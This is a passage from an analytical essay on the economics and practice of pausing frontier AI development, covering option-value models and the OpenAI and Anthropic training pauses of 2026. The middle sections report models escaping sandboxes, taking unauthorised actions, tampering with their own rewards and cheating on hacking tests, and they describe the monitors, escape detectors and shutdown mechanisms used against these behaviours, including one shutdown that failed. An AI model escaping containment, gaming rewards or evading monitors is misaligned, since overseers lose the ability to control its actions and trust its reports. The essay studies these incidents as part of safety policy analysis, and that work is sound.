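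Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that is *time-consistent*. Whatever has happened so far, the regulator can't find another rule for the remaining periods that is never worse and sometimes better. It therefore has no reason to abandon the policy and doesn't need a binding promise to keep it. This bears on the worry that restraint won't last, but only on the risk of the regulator changing its mind. The model has a single firm and no foreign competitor, so no rival can overtake the firm while it obeys the limit.

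A pause is a temporary speed limit of zero. The theorems don't imply that the limit should ever be zero. Whether it should depends on how much people learn by waiting and how much they learn by building. The developer in the worked example could first build the system at a tenth of full scale, with a tenth of the gains and losses. If running the small system reveals the danger with probability *e*, this route is worth 12 + 18*e*. With *e* at 0.5, that adds 9. A pause that reveals the danger with probability 0.1 adds at most 2, so building slowly would clearly be better than pausing.

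This comparison assumes that small systems do only small harm. If a system a tenth of the size could already escape its developer's control, the trial would risk the full loss of 100. Much of the dispute between supporters of a pause and supporters of a slowdown is about whether the next model is more like the small trial or the full system.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also say that the 2023 pause letter seems "premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal about benefits and dangers. The first reason is weak. In the worked example, a developer that goes ahead without pausing comes out fine four times in five, so a good result doesn't show that a pause would have been a mistake. They were also writing in early June 2026, the month before the attack on Hugging Face. Their second reason is better, because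 it concerns what people could have learned from a pause in 2023. Amodei similarly thinks the models of that time were too simple to be worth stopping for. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't conclude that nobody should ever slow down, and they leave open where a limit should lie today and who should set it.

They also consider the case in which people can make a dangerous technology safer over time, for example through safety research or new laws. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule, but the regulator has to account for repairs as well as learning when it sets the cap. In their model, repair becomes harder at higher levels of technology, which gives the regulator another reason to slow down early.

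### Acting on what the pause reveals

The calculation so far assumes that the developer stops whenever it finds a danger. If it stops only with probability *s*, the pause adds 20*ds* − *c*. With *d* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.2, the pause is worthwhile only if *c* is less than 2. If the developer would resume whatever it learned, *s* is zero, so the option is worth nothing and the pause produces a net loss of *c*.

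In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, similarly separates the ability to make AI safer, the ability to judge how dangerous it is, and the ability to hold it back when necessary. These correspond roughly to *m*, *d* and *s* in the example. A developer can be good at one and bad at another. Better tests raise *d*, but the extra findings are wasted if competition would force the developer to lift the pause early.

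Outsiders find *s* hard to estimate because a company has good reason to say that it would stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is a demanding condition. A pause of a few weeks is much more likely to show that one model cheats on its tests or that one environment has a flaw, and a company can respond to such findings by fixing the problem and carrying on. To estimate *s*, an outsider would need to know what the company would do about a serious problem that it couldn't fix in time.

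### Pausing first and then negotiating

The AI Futures Project has turned the argument into a plan for the United States, which Lifland (2026) sets out in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Under this plan, the country would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they can without losing to China, while the United States looks for ways to slow China down.

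Lifland doesn't expect the first pause to make AI safe. He thinks that would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Most of the pause's value lies in the chance of a much longer agreement. The group's scenario *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, describes one in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

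A weak pause could be worthwhile if it makes such a deal more likely. For example, suppose the pause has a 0.1 probability of revealing a danger and a downside of 4, for a net loss of 2 on its own. If a deal would give researchers enough time to find any danger, and we ignore the deal's own downsides, the pause is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a deal by about 11 percentage points or more. Deals that the two governments would have reached without the pause don't count toward that increase.

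According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), Amodei thinks the United States should pause only if China does too. He puts the chance of that at "very low", but adds that "we should try". He and Lifland both want an agreement with China, but they disagree about whether an American pause should come before it.

There is little evidence on whether pausing first would help. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, without a pause. That shows the two governments can agree on something, but a hotline requires them to give up far less than a long slowdown would. Pausing first also gives China a reason to draw out the talks, because only the United States would be standing still while they continued. In Gan's baseline the follower catches a halted leader in 12 months, so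 the talks would have to succeed or fail well before then for the United States to have enough of a lead left to resume slowly.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a similar plan for a single company. The company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and move the staff to alignment research and products. It would resume the paused work if others didn't follow. This pause can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything new about AI models, because it tests whether rivals will join in. Surveys and speeches test this poorly, since a rival can promise to pause and then not do it.

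Irving argues that to keep a promise like "we will pause if you do", a company has to act on ambiguous signs of what its rivals are doing, which companies tend not to do. He concludes that conditional promises are not always easier to get than a plain pause. But the same problem counts against the last step of both his own plan and Lifland's. Somebody has to decide that the others are not going to follow, or that China is determined to race, and people can disagree about that for months. Deciding too early means giving up on a deal that was still possible, and deciding too late means losing the lead.

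Alexander mainly objects to people who want companies to stop unilaterally but have no plan for what happens if the race continues. Lifland and Irving both have a plan, but Alexander's point about timing still applies to them, because a pause made to persuade others uses up some of the lead that a later pause for research would need. Pausing first makes most sense to someone who, like Lifland, thinks a few months of last-minute research would not be enough anyway.

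### Amodei's case for slowing without stopping

In his November essay, Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Each reason is stronger against some kinds of pause than others.

The first counts against a pause without China, but it isn't a reason to refuse a joint pause, and Amodei doesn't treat it as one.

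The second is personal as well as economic. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Delay would therefore mean more deaths. But a slowdown that postpones cures by three months harms patients as much as a three-month pause does. This is a reason to keep the delay short, but it doesn't favour one form of delay over the other.

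The third reason is the most disputed. Amodei writes that with the right choices, people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He adds that Amodei has to believe it, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to raise standards there. Lifland doubts that anyone is just a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

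Amodei wants companies to slow down, mainly because AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors. His main tool is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. This is much like Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit. The company still builds and learns from the new model, but it has to wait before taking the next step, and the regulator can adjust the wait as it learns more.

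Lifland likes the idea but thinks it is too weak. In his group's model, if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He calls both figures highly uncertain. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout. In the same essay, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to pretraining. In the model, this causes a delay of only two or three days because other research continues, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

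These estimates are a problem for Amodei's own plan. He wants an extra year or two, but his proposed waiting period would provide less than half a year. American companies can't make up the difference by giving up their lead. Amodei says they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He hopes to slow China through export controls on chips, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Slowing China might extend a lead of several months to a year or more. If Lifland is right that the work needs many years, that would still not be enough without an agreement with China.

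## What a pause can teach: the training pauses of 2026

A pause has option value only if it might produce information that changes the next decision. A developer can make that more likely by planning the pause as an experiment, which requires a question, something to measure, a rule for restarting, and at least one possible result that would make the developer act differently.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its models can break out of their sandboxes, the sealed computing environments where it trains them. Before pausing training, it decides to resume only after the models have tried to break out 3,000 times and failed every time. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the company can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, which is one in a thousand for 3,000 attempts. If an attempt succeeds, engineers repair the sandbox and start the count again.

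A company that pauses training for two weeks, strengthens its security and resumes on the planned day is probably safer than before. But it would have resumed regardless of what it found, and nobody can tell afterwards how much the pause achieved.

Stopping can still be right without a plan like this. A company whose agents are attacking someone else's computers should stop them first and design studies later. But the case for pauses as cheap experiments needs more than that, and the pauses of 2026 offer a first chance to check it. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some frontier work twice between July and November:

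| | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face break-in, and early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | RL on the newest models meant for release, and the largest planned RL run | Two weeks; the large run until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised actions by Claude models during security tests | Higher-risk RL on unreleased models, and some security tests | Several weeks; part of it longer |
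| OpenAI, autumn | A research model's escape from an offline environment on 20 September | Training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | Until 1 October |
| Anthropic, winter | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

### OpenAI's summer pause

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI cut off research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code. The two-week halt in RL was in addition to these restrictions. Smaller training runs continued, partly to see how the models behaved. Chief executive Sam Altman gave another reason for slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they pursued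 aims their developers did not intend.

The pause produced some things an outsider can measure. OpenAI set a target of 30 minutes for its monitoring system to raise an alert after it detects worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should stop the run. OpenAI also said that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being watched.

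The restart rule was much vaguer. On 18 August OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before beginning its largest RL run, but it did not say publicly how much would be enough. Ten days later the run was going again, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

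OpenAI did publish test results. In one test, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in a set designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol.

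These numbers are useful for deciding whether to release Astra, but they don't measure what the pause achieved. Sol and Astra are different models, and OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running lines of work, some of which begin in pretraining. To isolate the effect of the pause, the company would have to run the same test on versions of Astra from before and after the pause.

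A smaller OpenAI pause, earlier in the summer, was closer to an experiment. The company had given some staff access to a model built to work on one task for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in ways no existing test covered. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. The question was specific, and the answer changed how the company tests models. But staff discovered the failures by using the model, and the pause gave them time to respond. OpenAI concluded that gradual deployment is valuable, which fits Koh and Sanguanmoo's point that people learn some things only by building.

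### Anthropic's summer pause and its spring freeze

In mid-August, as Axios reported, Anthropic argued that its safety guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had itself paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks, the software in which the model attempts them, and the rule that scores the model. If "several weeks" is accurate, Anthropic had probably already paused some of this work when it made its mid-August argument. Mills and Sabin (2026) also pointed out the change of position in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

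The company used automated monitors to search records of its recent internal tests. It found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox and reached something outside without authorization. Models had exploited several faulty configurations, but had not compromised any outside system by doing so. The company then built a detector that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Engineers modified the detector for use in training so that training would not reward a model for learning to evade it.

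By the end of August most RL had resumed. Some environments were still closed pending human review, and others pending an improved detector. Tying each environment's restart to a particular step is better than setting one restart date for the whole company, because the environment stays closed until staff have completed that step.

Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment. It deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments where the model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. These results gave the company a good reason to spend more on cleaning up its environments.

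However, researchers could have done this study without a pause. A company can learn much of what it wants to know about its models while training continues, so the value of a pause lies in what the company could not have learned during normal work.

Anthropic's April freeze shows what a pause might teach. The company was creating RL environments faster than it could vet them, and faults were accumulating. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the models' written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. So it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. The reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could get by cheating.

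The freeze mattered because reviewers can never finish checking a collection that grows faster than they can check it. If a team creates 100 environments a week and reviewers can check only 80, the backlog grows by 20 a week. A four-week freeze lets them clear 320 from the backlog. The freeze also had a measurable result, and any environment found faulty stayed out until someone had fixed it. Of the episodes in 2026, this one probably comes closest to the standard, although Anthropic stopped only changes to its environments and did not describe the freeze as a halt to frontier training.

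It still missed a lot. Human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. In the same months Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria for each team to meet before it returned to its old job. Most teams had met them by early summer. But Anthropic overlooked model evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside organisations, and the incidents it reported in July happened in that kind of evaluation. A pause teaches people about the systems they choose to examine, and a clean result there is weak evidence about the rest.

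Anthropic agreed to give the independent evaluator METR broad access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks to investigate those incidents. As an outsider, METR can examine things the company might not think to check.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large RL run, a research model reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. That met the company's August target for detecting trouble, but the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A drill in August might have exposed the same fault without an escape.

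This time OpenAI named its conditions for restarting when it announced the pause. It would first confirm that its fixes worked and carry out more adversarial testing, in which people or AI agents deliberately attack the system. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, and planned a new run with better alignment. In a statement carried by KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders could in principle check that a round of testing was completed, but would find it hard to check how confident OpenAI was.

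OpenAI restarted RL and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. That was 11 days after the escape and six days after the public announcement of the pause. The company did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements would have thought training was still paused.

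After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI removed many of the connections through which a model in training could reach the internet, but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication. It then used a large amount of computing power to have AI agents attack the remaining connections. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026) reported that the agents found weaknesses in nearly all the remaining services that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI repaired the flaws and told its suppliers about them. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, said that OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in widely used software. More importantly, OpenAI's policy is now to run frontier training without internet access until it believes that its safeguards are good enough.

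This is the most valuable finding from any of the company pauses of 2026, but it also counts against the summer pause. Unless OpenAI introduced all of these weaknesses in September, some already existed when it restarted its largest run. This means that *d*, the chance in the earlier worked example that the pause reveals a danger that exists, was well below 1. OpenAI had said in August that much of its security work was unfinished. In early September, Steven Adler, the former employee who called the summer pauses a good first step, told Nolan that serious preventive controls "still seem to be missing", 18 days before the escape.

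OpenAI didn't find everything during the September pause either. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety group, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The company had resumed training three weeks earlier. If OpenAI had made its restart depend on the outside groups' tests as well as its own, it would have waited longer and probably learned more.

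### Anthropic's delay without an incident

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is unusual because nothing had just gone wrong. He wrote, as quoted by StanislavKrym, that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from RL, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to safety-related projects.

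Amodei said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause therefore has an earliest end date and a condition for ending, and unsatisfactory progress could change what Anthropic does next. But Anthropic itself judges whether the condition is met, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had met its standard or lowered it to fit the schedule.

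A more informative pause wouldn't be hard to design. Before January, the company could publish a fixed test of how often its models take forbidden actions, along with the score at which it would postpone pretraining again. It could also hire outsiders to try to steal a dummy set of weights, and say in advance how long the weights must withstand the attempts. An auditor could hold the details that have to stay secret.

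*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the other measure announced that day is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve future ones. Amodei offers this as an experiment, and it could easily become a good one if Anthropic recorded the date on which staff discover each serious fault in a new model. If most turn up after day 14, the wait is too short, which would support the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from legislation. If nearly all turn up in the first three days, a longer wait may add little. The company would also get a new observation with every model, instead of having to draw conclusions from one pause after one incident.

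### Why a six-week delay may buy only days

Lifland expects the world to gain only two or three days from the six-week pretraining delay, or about 5 to 7% of its length. There are good reasons why delaying one activity by six weeks might delay the outcome by far less.

Most work other than pretraining continues during the pause. While Anthropic waits to pretrain its next model, it can improve its current one through RL, look for more efficient methods and prepare the data for the delayed run. If recent gains have come mostly from post-training, as Samuel Hammond believes, the delay does not interrupt the most productive work.

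The late run can also make up some of the lost time. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, it has about 17% more after six weeks. A pretraining run that would have taken 90 days in November might then take about 77, if the company can use all the extra chips for it. The run would finish 29 days late instead of 42. Better methods found in the meantime could shorten the delay further. A later milestone would slip by the full 29 days only if everything else had to wait for that model.

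The 14-day waiting period is shorter but affects progress more. Lifland estimates that it would delay automated AI research by two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by four, assuming Anthropic applies the wait to every new model while AI takes over AI research. Each wait delays the use of a new model to help build the next. The effect is probably larger for the later milestone because models improve faster towards the end, so a researcher who must use a two-week-old model is further behind the best one available.

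| Measure | What it restricts | Median estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | One stage of one model | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | Use of every new model in AI research | About 2 weeks to automated AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

All these numbers come from one group's model, and the real uncertainty is large. But the ranking seems right even if the figures are several times too high or too low. A pause aimed at the point where AI speeds up its own development should gain more time than a longer pause in work that researchers can do later or replace with something else.

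Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland's estimate is roughly correct, this exaggerates both what Anthropic gives up and what the world gains, because a three-day delay in capabilities loses the company only about three days to its rivals. The main benefit probably comes from the staff who work on safety during the pause. A hundred of them working for six weeks do about 11.5 person-years of work, though whether that matters for safety depends on how much they can accomplish. Taking them away from frontier work might delay Anthropic somewhat more than Lifland's figure of a few days, which assumes that other research carries on.

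### The unknown productivity of safety research

Li Gan, the economist whose model of catching up featured earlier, has built a second model around this unknown. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a government promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning that people permanently lose control of AI, below about 1%. It also promises to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months, so that a rival can't overtake. The government must write its rules before it knows how much protection a month of safety research produces.

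In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of the monthly hazards. A hazard of 1% a month gives a probability of about 11% over a year (*H* = 0.12) and about 26% over 30 months (*H* = 0.3), so even a government that kept its promise could be running a very large risk.

Each unit of safety knowledge lowers the hazard of every later model by the same proportion. Gan's calculation then goes as follows:

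- Without protection, the most advanced model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
- If the company puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity that Gan uses as a baseline. The whole job takes at least 17.2 months.
- Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the government allows another 12. That leaves at most 30 months.
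- If *a* is the true productivity as a fraction of the baseline, the job takes 17.2/*a* months. It fits into 30 months only if *a* is at least 0.57.

If safety research is half as productive as the baseline, the job takes more than 34 months, and the government cannot keep both promises. It must accept either more danger or a longer delay. If research is twice as productive as the baseline, the job takes less than nine months. Nobody has measured how productive the research is, so the same extra year could be more than enough or far too short.

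Meeting the 0.57 minimum isn't enough, because the company also has to use computing power to build the models. Gan proposes a plan called learn-then-replay, in which the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, but later. By then its computing power has grown, so it needs a smaller share to do the same research. If computing power doubles every six months, a company that waits a year needs one-eighth of it instead of one-half, and can put the rest into safety. This plan works if productivity is at least about 0.7 of the baseline, which is 21% above the minimum that any plan needs.

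At that level, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose all the value they would have received from AI services in the first two years, and 13% over five years. If the government knew that the productivity of safety research was at the baseline, the plan of this type with the smallest loss to customers would need only 7.5 months of learning first, and customers would lose 4.1% over five years. Good evidence about that productivity is therefore valuable even if it doesn't make any model safer by itself.

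The fall from 75% to 8% follows from the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. The 75%, the 18 months of development at full speed and the 12 months before a rival catches up are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan also fitted the baseline productivity to the project's judgements, so the 0.57 is a fraction of a baseline that is also a guess. The assumed growth in computing power is better supported, because it is based on how much computing developers have used for training since the early 2010s. Gan derives the number of halvings, the minimum productivity, the remaining 8% risk and the cost to customers from these inputs. The model also assumes that safety knowledge gained on today's systems continues to protect later ones. If some of it becomes useless as models change, the company will need its research to be more productive to keep both promises.

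None of the 2026 pauses measured this productivity, although OpenAI and Anthropic had most of what they needed for a rough attempt. A company could record how much computing power and staff time it uses for safety work during a pause, and measure how often the *same* model takes forbidden actions before and after. If the rate fell from 8% to 2%, the company would know how much of each it took to halve the rate twice. Forbidden actions in a test are not the same as an irreversible loss of control, so this wouldn't supply the number that Gan's government needs. But several such measurements would show whether returns were rising or falling as models became more capable, which would help in deciding whether to pause now or later.

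Gan also separates the danger of running an existing model from the danger of training a stronger one. A halt to training removes the second danger for as long as it lasts, but the first keeps accumulating. OpenAI's September pause addressed some of both, because it also stopped the company's most capable models from using tools in-house. Anthropic's pretraining delay postpones one large step up in capability while current models stay in use. The delay may still be justified, but the extra months carry some risk, and a company should have a good idea of what it will do with them.

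### Does pausing once make the next pause easier?

Supporters of small pauses also argue that a pause is useful practice, even if it gains almost no time and reveals nothing new about the models. After one pause, a company's engineers have found all the places where frontier training happens, its managers have decided who can order a stop, and its staff have learned how to restart safely. The company can then act at once when a more serious reason to pause comes along. Lifland thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is useful partly as practice.

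OpenAI's record gives this some support. Its September pause covered more work than the summer one yet was shorter, possibly because the company had already sorted its workloads by risk and moved some to better-protected systems. But the repairs may have been simpler, or the pressure to restart greater. The vulnerabilities that outsiders reported in October also make it hard to treat the quick restart as proof of skill. The failed shutdown is better evidence for practising. OpenAI had a rule for stopping dangerous runs, but it didn't learn that the mechanism was faulty until it needed it. In September the company said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged, which is a good reason to rehearse.

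Anthropic's case is suggestive too. In August it argued that it didn't need a pause like OpenAI's, but by the end of November it had delayed pretraining without an incident forcing it to. Having reassigned many staff in the spring probably made it easier to do so again. But between August and November, Amodei had also become more worried about how fast AI was improving, and Nolan observed in September that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. Anthropic might have delayed pretraining even if it had never paused before.

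The obvious objection is that most of these pauses followed an incident. After an AI agent has broken into another company's computers, managers have a specific fault to repair, and politicians and customers are demanding action. Continuing may be worse for the company than stopping. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also had incidents at about the same time, so neither had to pause while its closest competitor kept going. A company considering a pause because of a danger that hasn't yet appeared has no specific fault to repair, no such outside pressure and no obvious point at which the work is finished, and its rivals may have no reason to stop. The pseudonymous AI commentator Roon, whom Nolan quotes, welcomed the summer pauses but wanted the next one to come "proactively", before another loss of control.

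The objection is convincing about willingness to pause, but much less so about skill. Engineers who can find and stop every training run after a break-in can also do it without one, and the shutdown switch works or fails in the same way whatever the reason for using it. But a manager who agreed to stop during a scandal may refuse when everything seems fine, and earlier practice may not change that.

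Companies that pause for a couple of weeks at a time get better at short pauses and quick restarts, but they learn little about how to keep researchers and investors through a year without frontier training, or how to check whether a competitor has stopped. They might even learn to treat two weeks of security work as the normal response to any alarm, including one that calls for much more.

A planned drill would provide better evidence than another emergency. A company could let an outside evaluator choose a date without warning, then stop all frontier training for three days. The evaluator would record how long the shutdown took, which runs continued despite it, and how long the stopped runs took to restart. The drill would delay training by a few days and would test the company's ability to pause when there is no crisis to help. It would be weaker evidence of the company's willingness to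 pause, since three days are easy to promise.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is the only real test so far of whether a company is willing to pause, and it isn't over. If Anthropic starts pretraining on schedule in January and publishes little about what improved, it will have shown only that it can postpone one stage of training for six weeks. Delaying again after tests fell short, while OpenAI or Google kept training, would be much stronger evidence that a company can hold back without an incident forcing it to.

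## What a pause costs: chips, staff, revenue and lead

Whether Anthropic would delay its next model a second time depends partly on what it loses from the first delay. The worked example of option value used one number, *c*, for everything a developer gives up by pausing. In practice, *c* is the sum of very different losses. Idle chips lose value every day, while staff may all stay for weeks before several leave in a month. A developer can avoid some of these losses almost entirely, though sometimes only by giving up part of what the pause was for.

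### Idle chips

If a developer owns its chips, a pause doesn't change what it paid for them, but the developer loses some of the time in which they are worth using. Accountants measure this loss with depreciation, which spreads the price of a machine over the years its owner expects to use it. In the simplest version, a $50,000 server that lasts five years adds $10,000 a year to the owner's expenses.

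Suppose a $10 billion cluster stands idle for 11 days, the time OpenAI took to restart after the escape of September 2026. If the cluster lasts five years, it loses about $5.5 million in value a day, so the pause costs about $60 million. If it lasts three years, it loses $9.1 million a day and the pause costs about $100 million. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company filing described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, it takes in $60 million in about eight hours.

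Companies disagree about how long the chips last, and an owner that assumes a longer life reports higher profits. Alphabet and Microsoft assume six years, up from three in 2020, according to Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates* (2025). Meta assumed four to five years until 2024, then moved to 5.5 years for certain servers, according to filings that Fortune (2025) examined. The change cut Meta's depreciation by $2.3 billion over nine months in which it made more than $60 billion before tax. In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five.

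Outsiders often estimate a much shorter useful life for the chips. Michael Burry, the investor portrayed in *The Big Short*, thinks two to three years is realistic. According to the National Law Review, he estimates that using those figures could reduce the big cloud companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion over several years. An analyst quoted by Fortune says one to two years, because Nvidia now releases new chips every year instead of every 18 to 24 months. Nvidia, which has a financial interest in longer estimates, says its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they stay in heavy use that long.

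Switching a chip off reduces wear, but the chip still loses value as better ones arrive, and the analyst's estimate assumes that chips lose value this way. Spreading the price evenly over a chip's life also understates the loss on new equipment. If the cluster's value fell by 40% a year, 11 idle days would cost about $150 million when it was new and $33 million when it was three years old. A developer that has to leave some chips idle would therefore lose least by choosing the oldest.

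### Putting the chips to other work

OpenAI kept some work going in August, and it moved safety and alignment work into better-protected environments first. Anthropic's winter delay covers only pretraining, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. If so, Anthropic loses almost no chip time to the delay.

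The table shows how the loss on the $10 billion cluster shrinks if the pause stops work on only half of it.

| What happens for 11 days | Loss, five-year life | Loss, three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| The whole cluster stands idle | $60 million | $100 million |
| Only the half that did the paused work stands idle | $30 million | $50 million |
| That half does other work worth half as much | $15 million | $25 million |
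| That half does other work worth just as much | 0 | 0 |

The last row is optimistic, because each extra chip given to the same task usually achieves less. In Gan's model of safety research, customers normally get 45% of a developer's computing power. If they get all of it during a pause, their computing power more than doubles, but the service becomes only about 49% more valuable to them. If the half normally used for research goes to safety instead, safety work gets 11 times as much computing power, but learning is only about 2.2 times as fast.

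If every chip serves customers during the pause, safety researchers in the model learn at half their normal speed, less than a quarter of the speed they would reach with the research chips. Gan chose these curves for illustration, but there is probably a real conflict between using chips to earn revenue and using them to learn from the pause.

A developer that restarts with stricter safeguards may eventually spend more on them than it did on the pause, because their computing costs continue. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI told The Register it would not pass this overhead on to customers. At 20%, 55 days of monitoring takes as much computing time as halting the same chips for 11 days. OpenAI has not said how much of its computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total cost.

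### Computing contracts

Developers also rent chips, and they usually owe the rent even when the chips are idle. Anthropic's third-quarter filing lists about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, most of it for computing and infrastructure. That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). If the $895 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue works out at $68 billion a year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could easily fund a short pause. Over several years, though, it needs its revenue to keep growing.

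A pause can save more money when a company's computing contracts are short. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. It blamed the loss mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year deals, and it plans to replace the short-term commitments with multi-year ones. That makes sense if the company keeps operating at full capacity, but it would make a long pause more expensive, because Anthropic could let short contracts lapse but would still have to pay for multi-year ones.

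Some contracts can be cancelled, but only with notice. SpaceX, which owns xAI, disclosed in May 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and its more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice. If the chips stood idle for 11 days, Anthropic would still have to pay about $450 million for them. In a year-long pause, it could stop paying after three months, but it would then need to find other chips before restarting.

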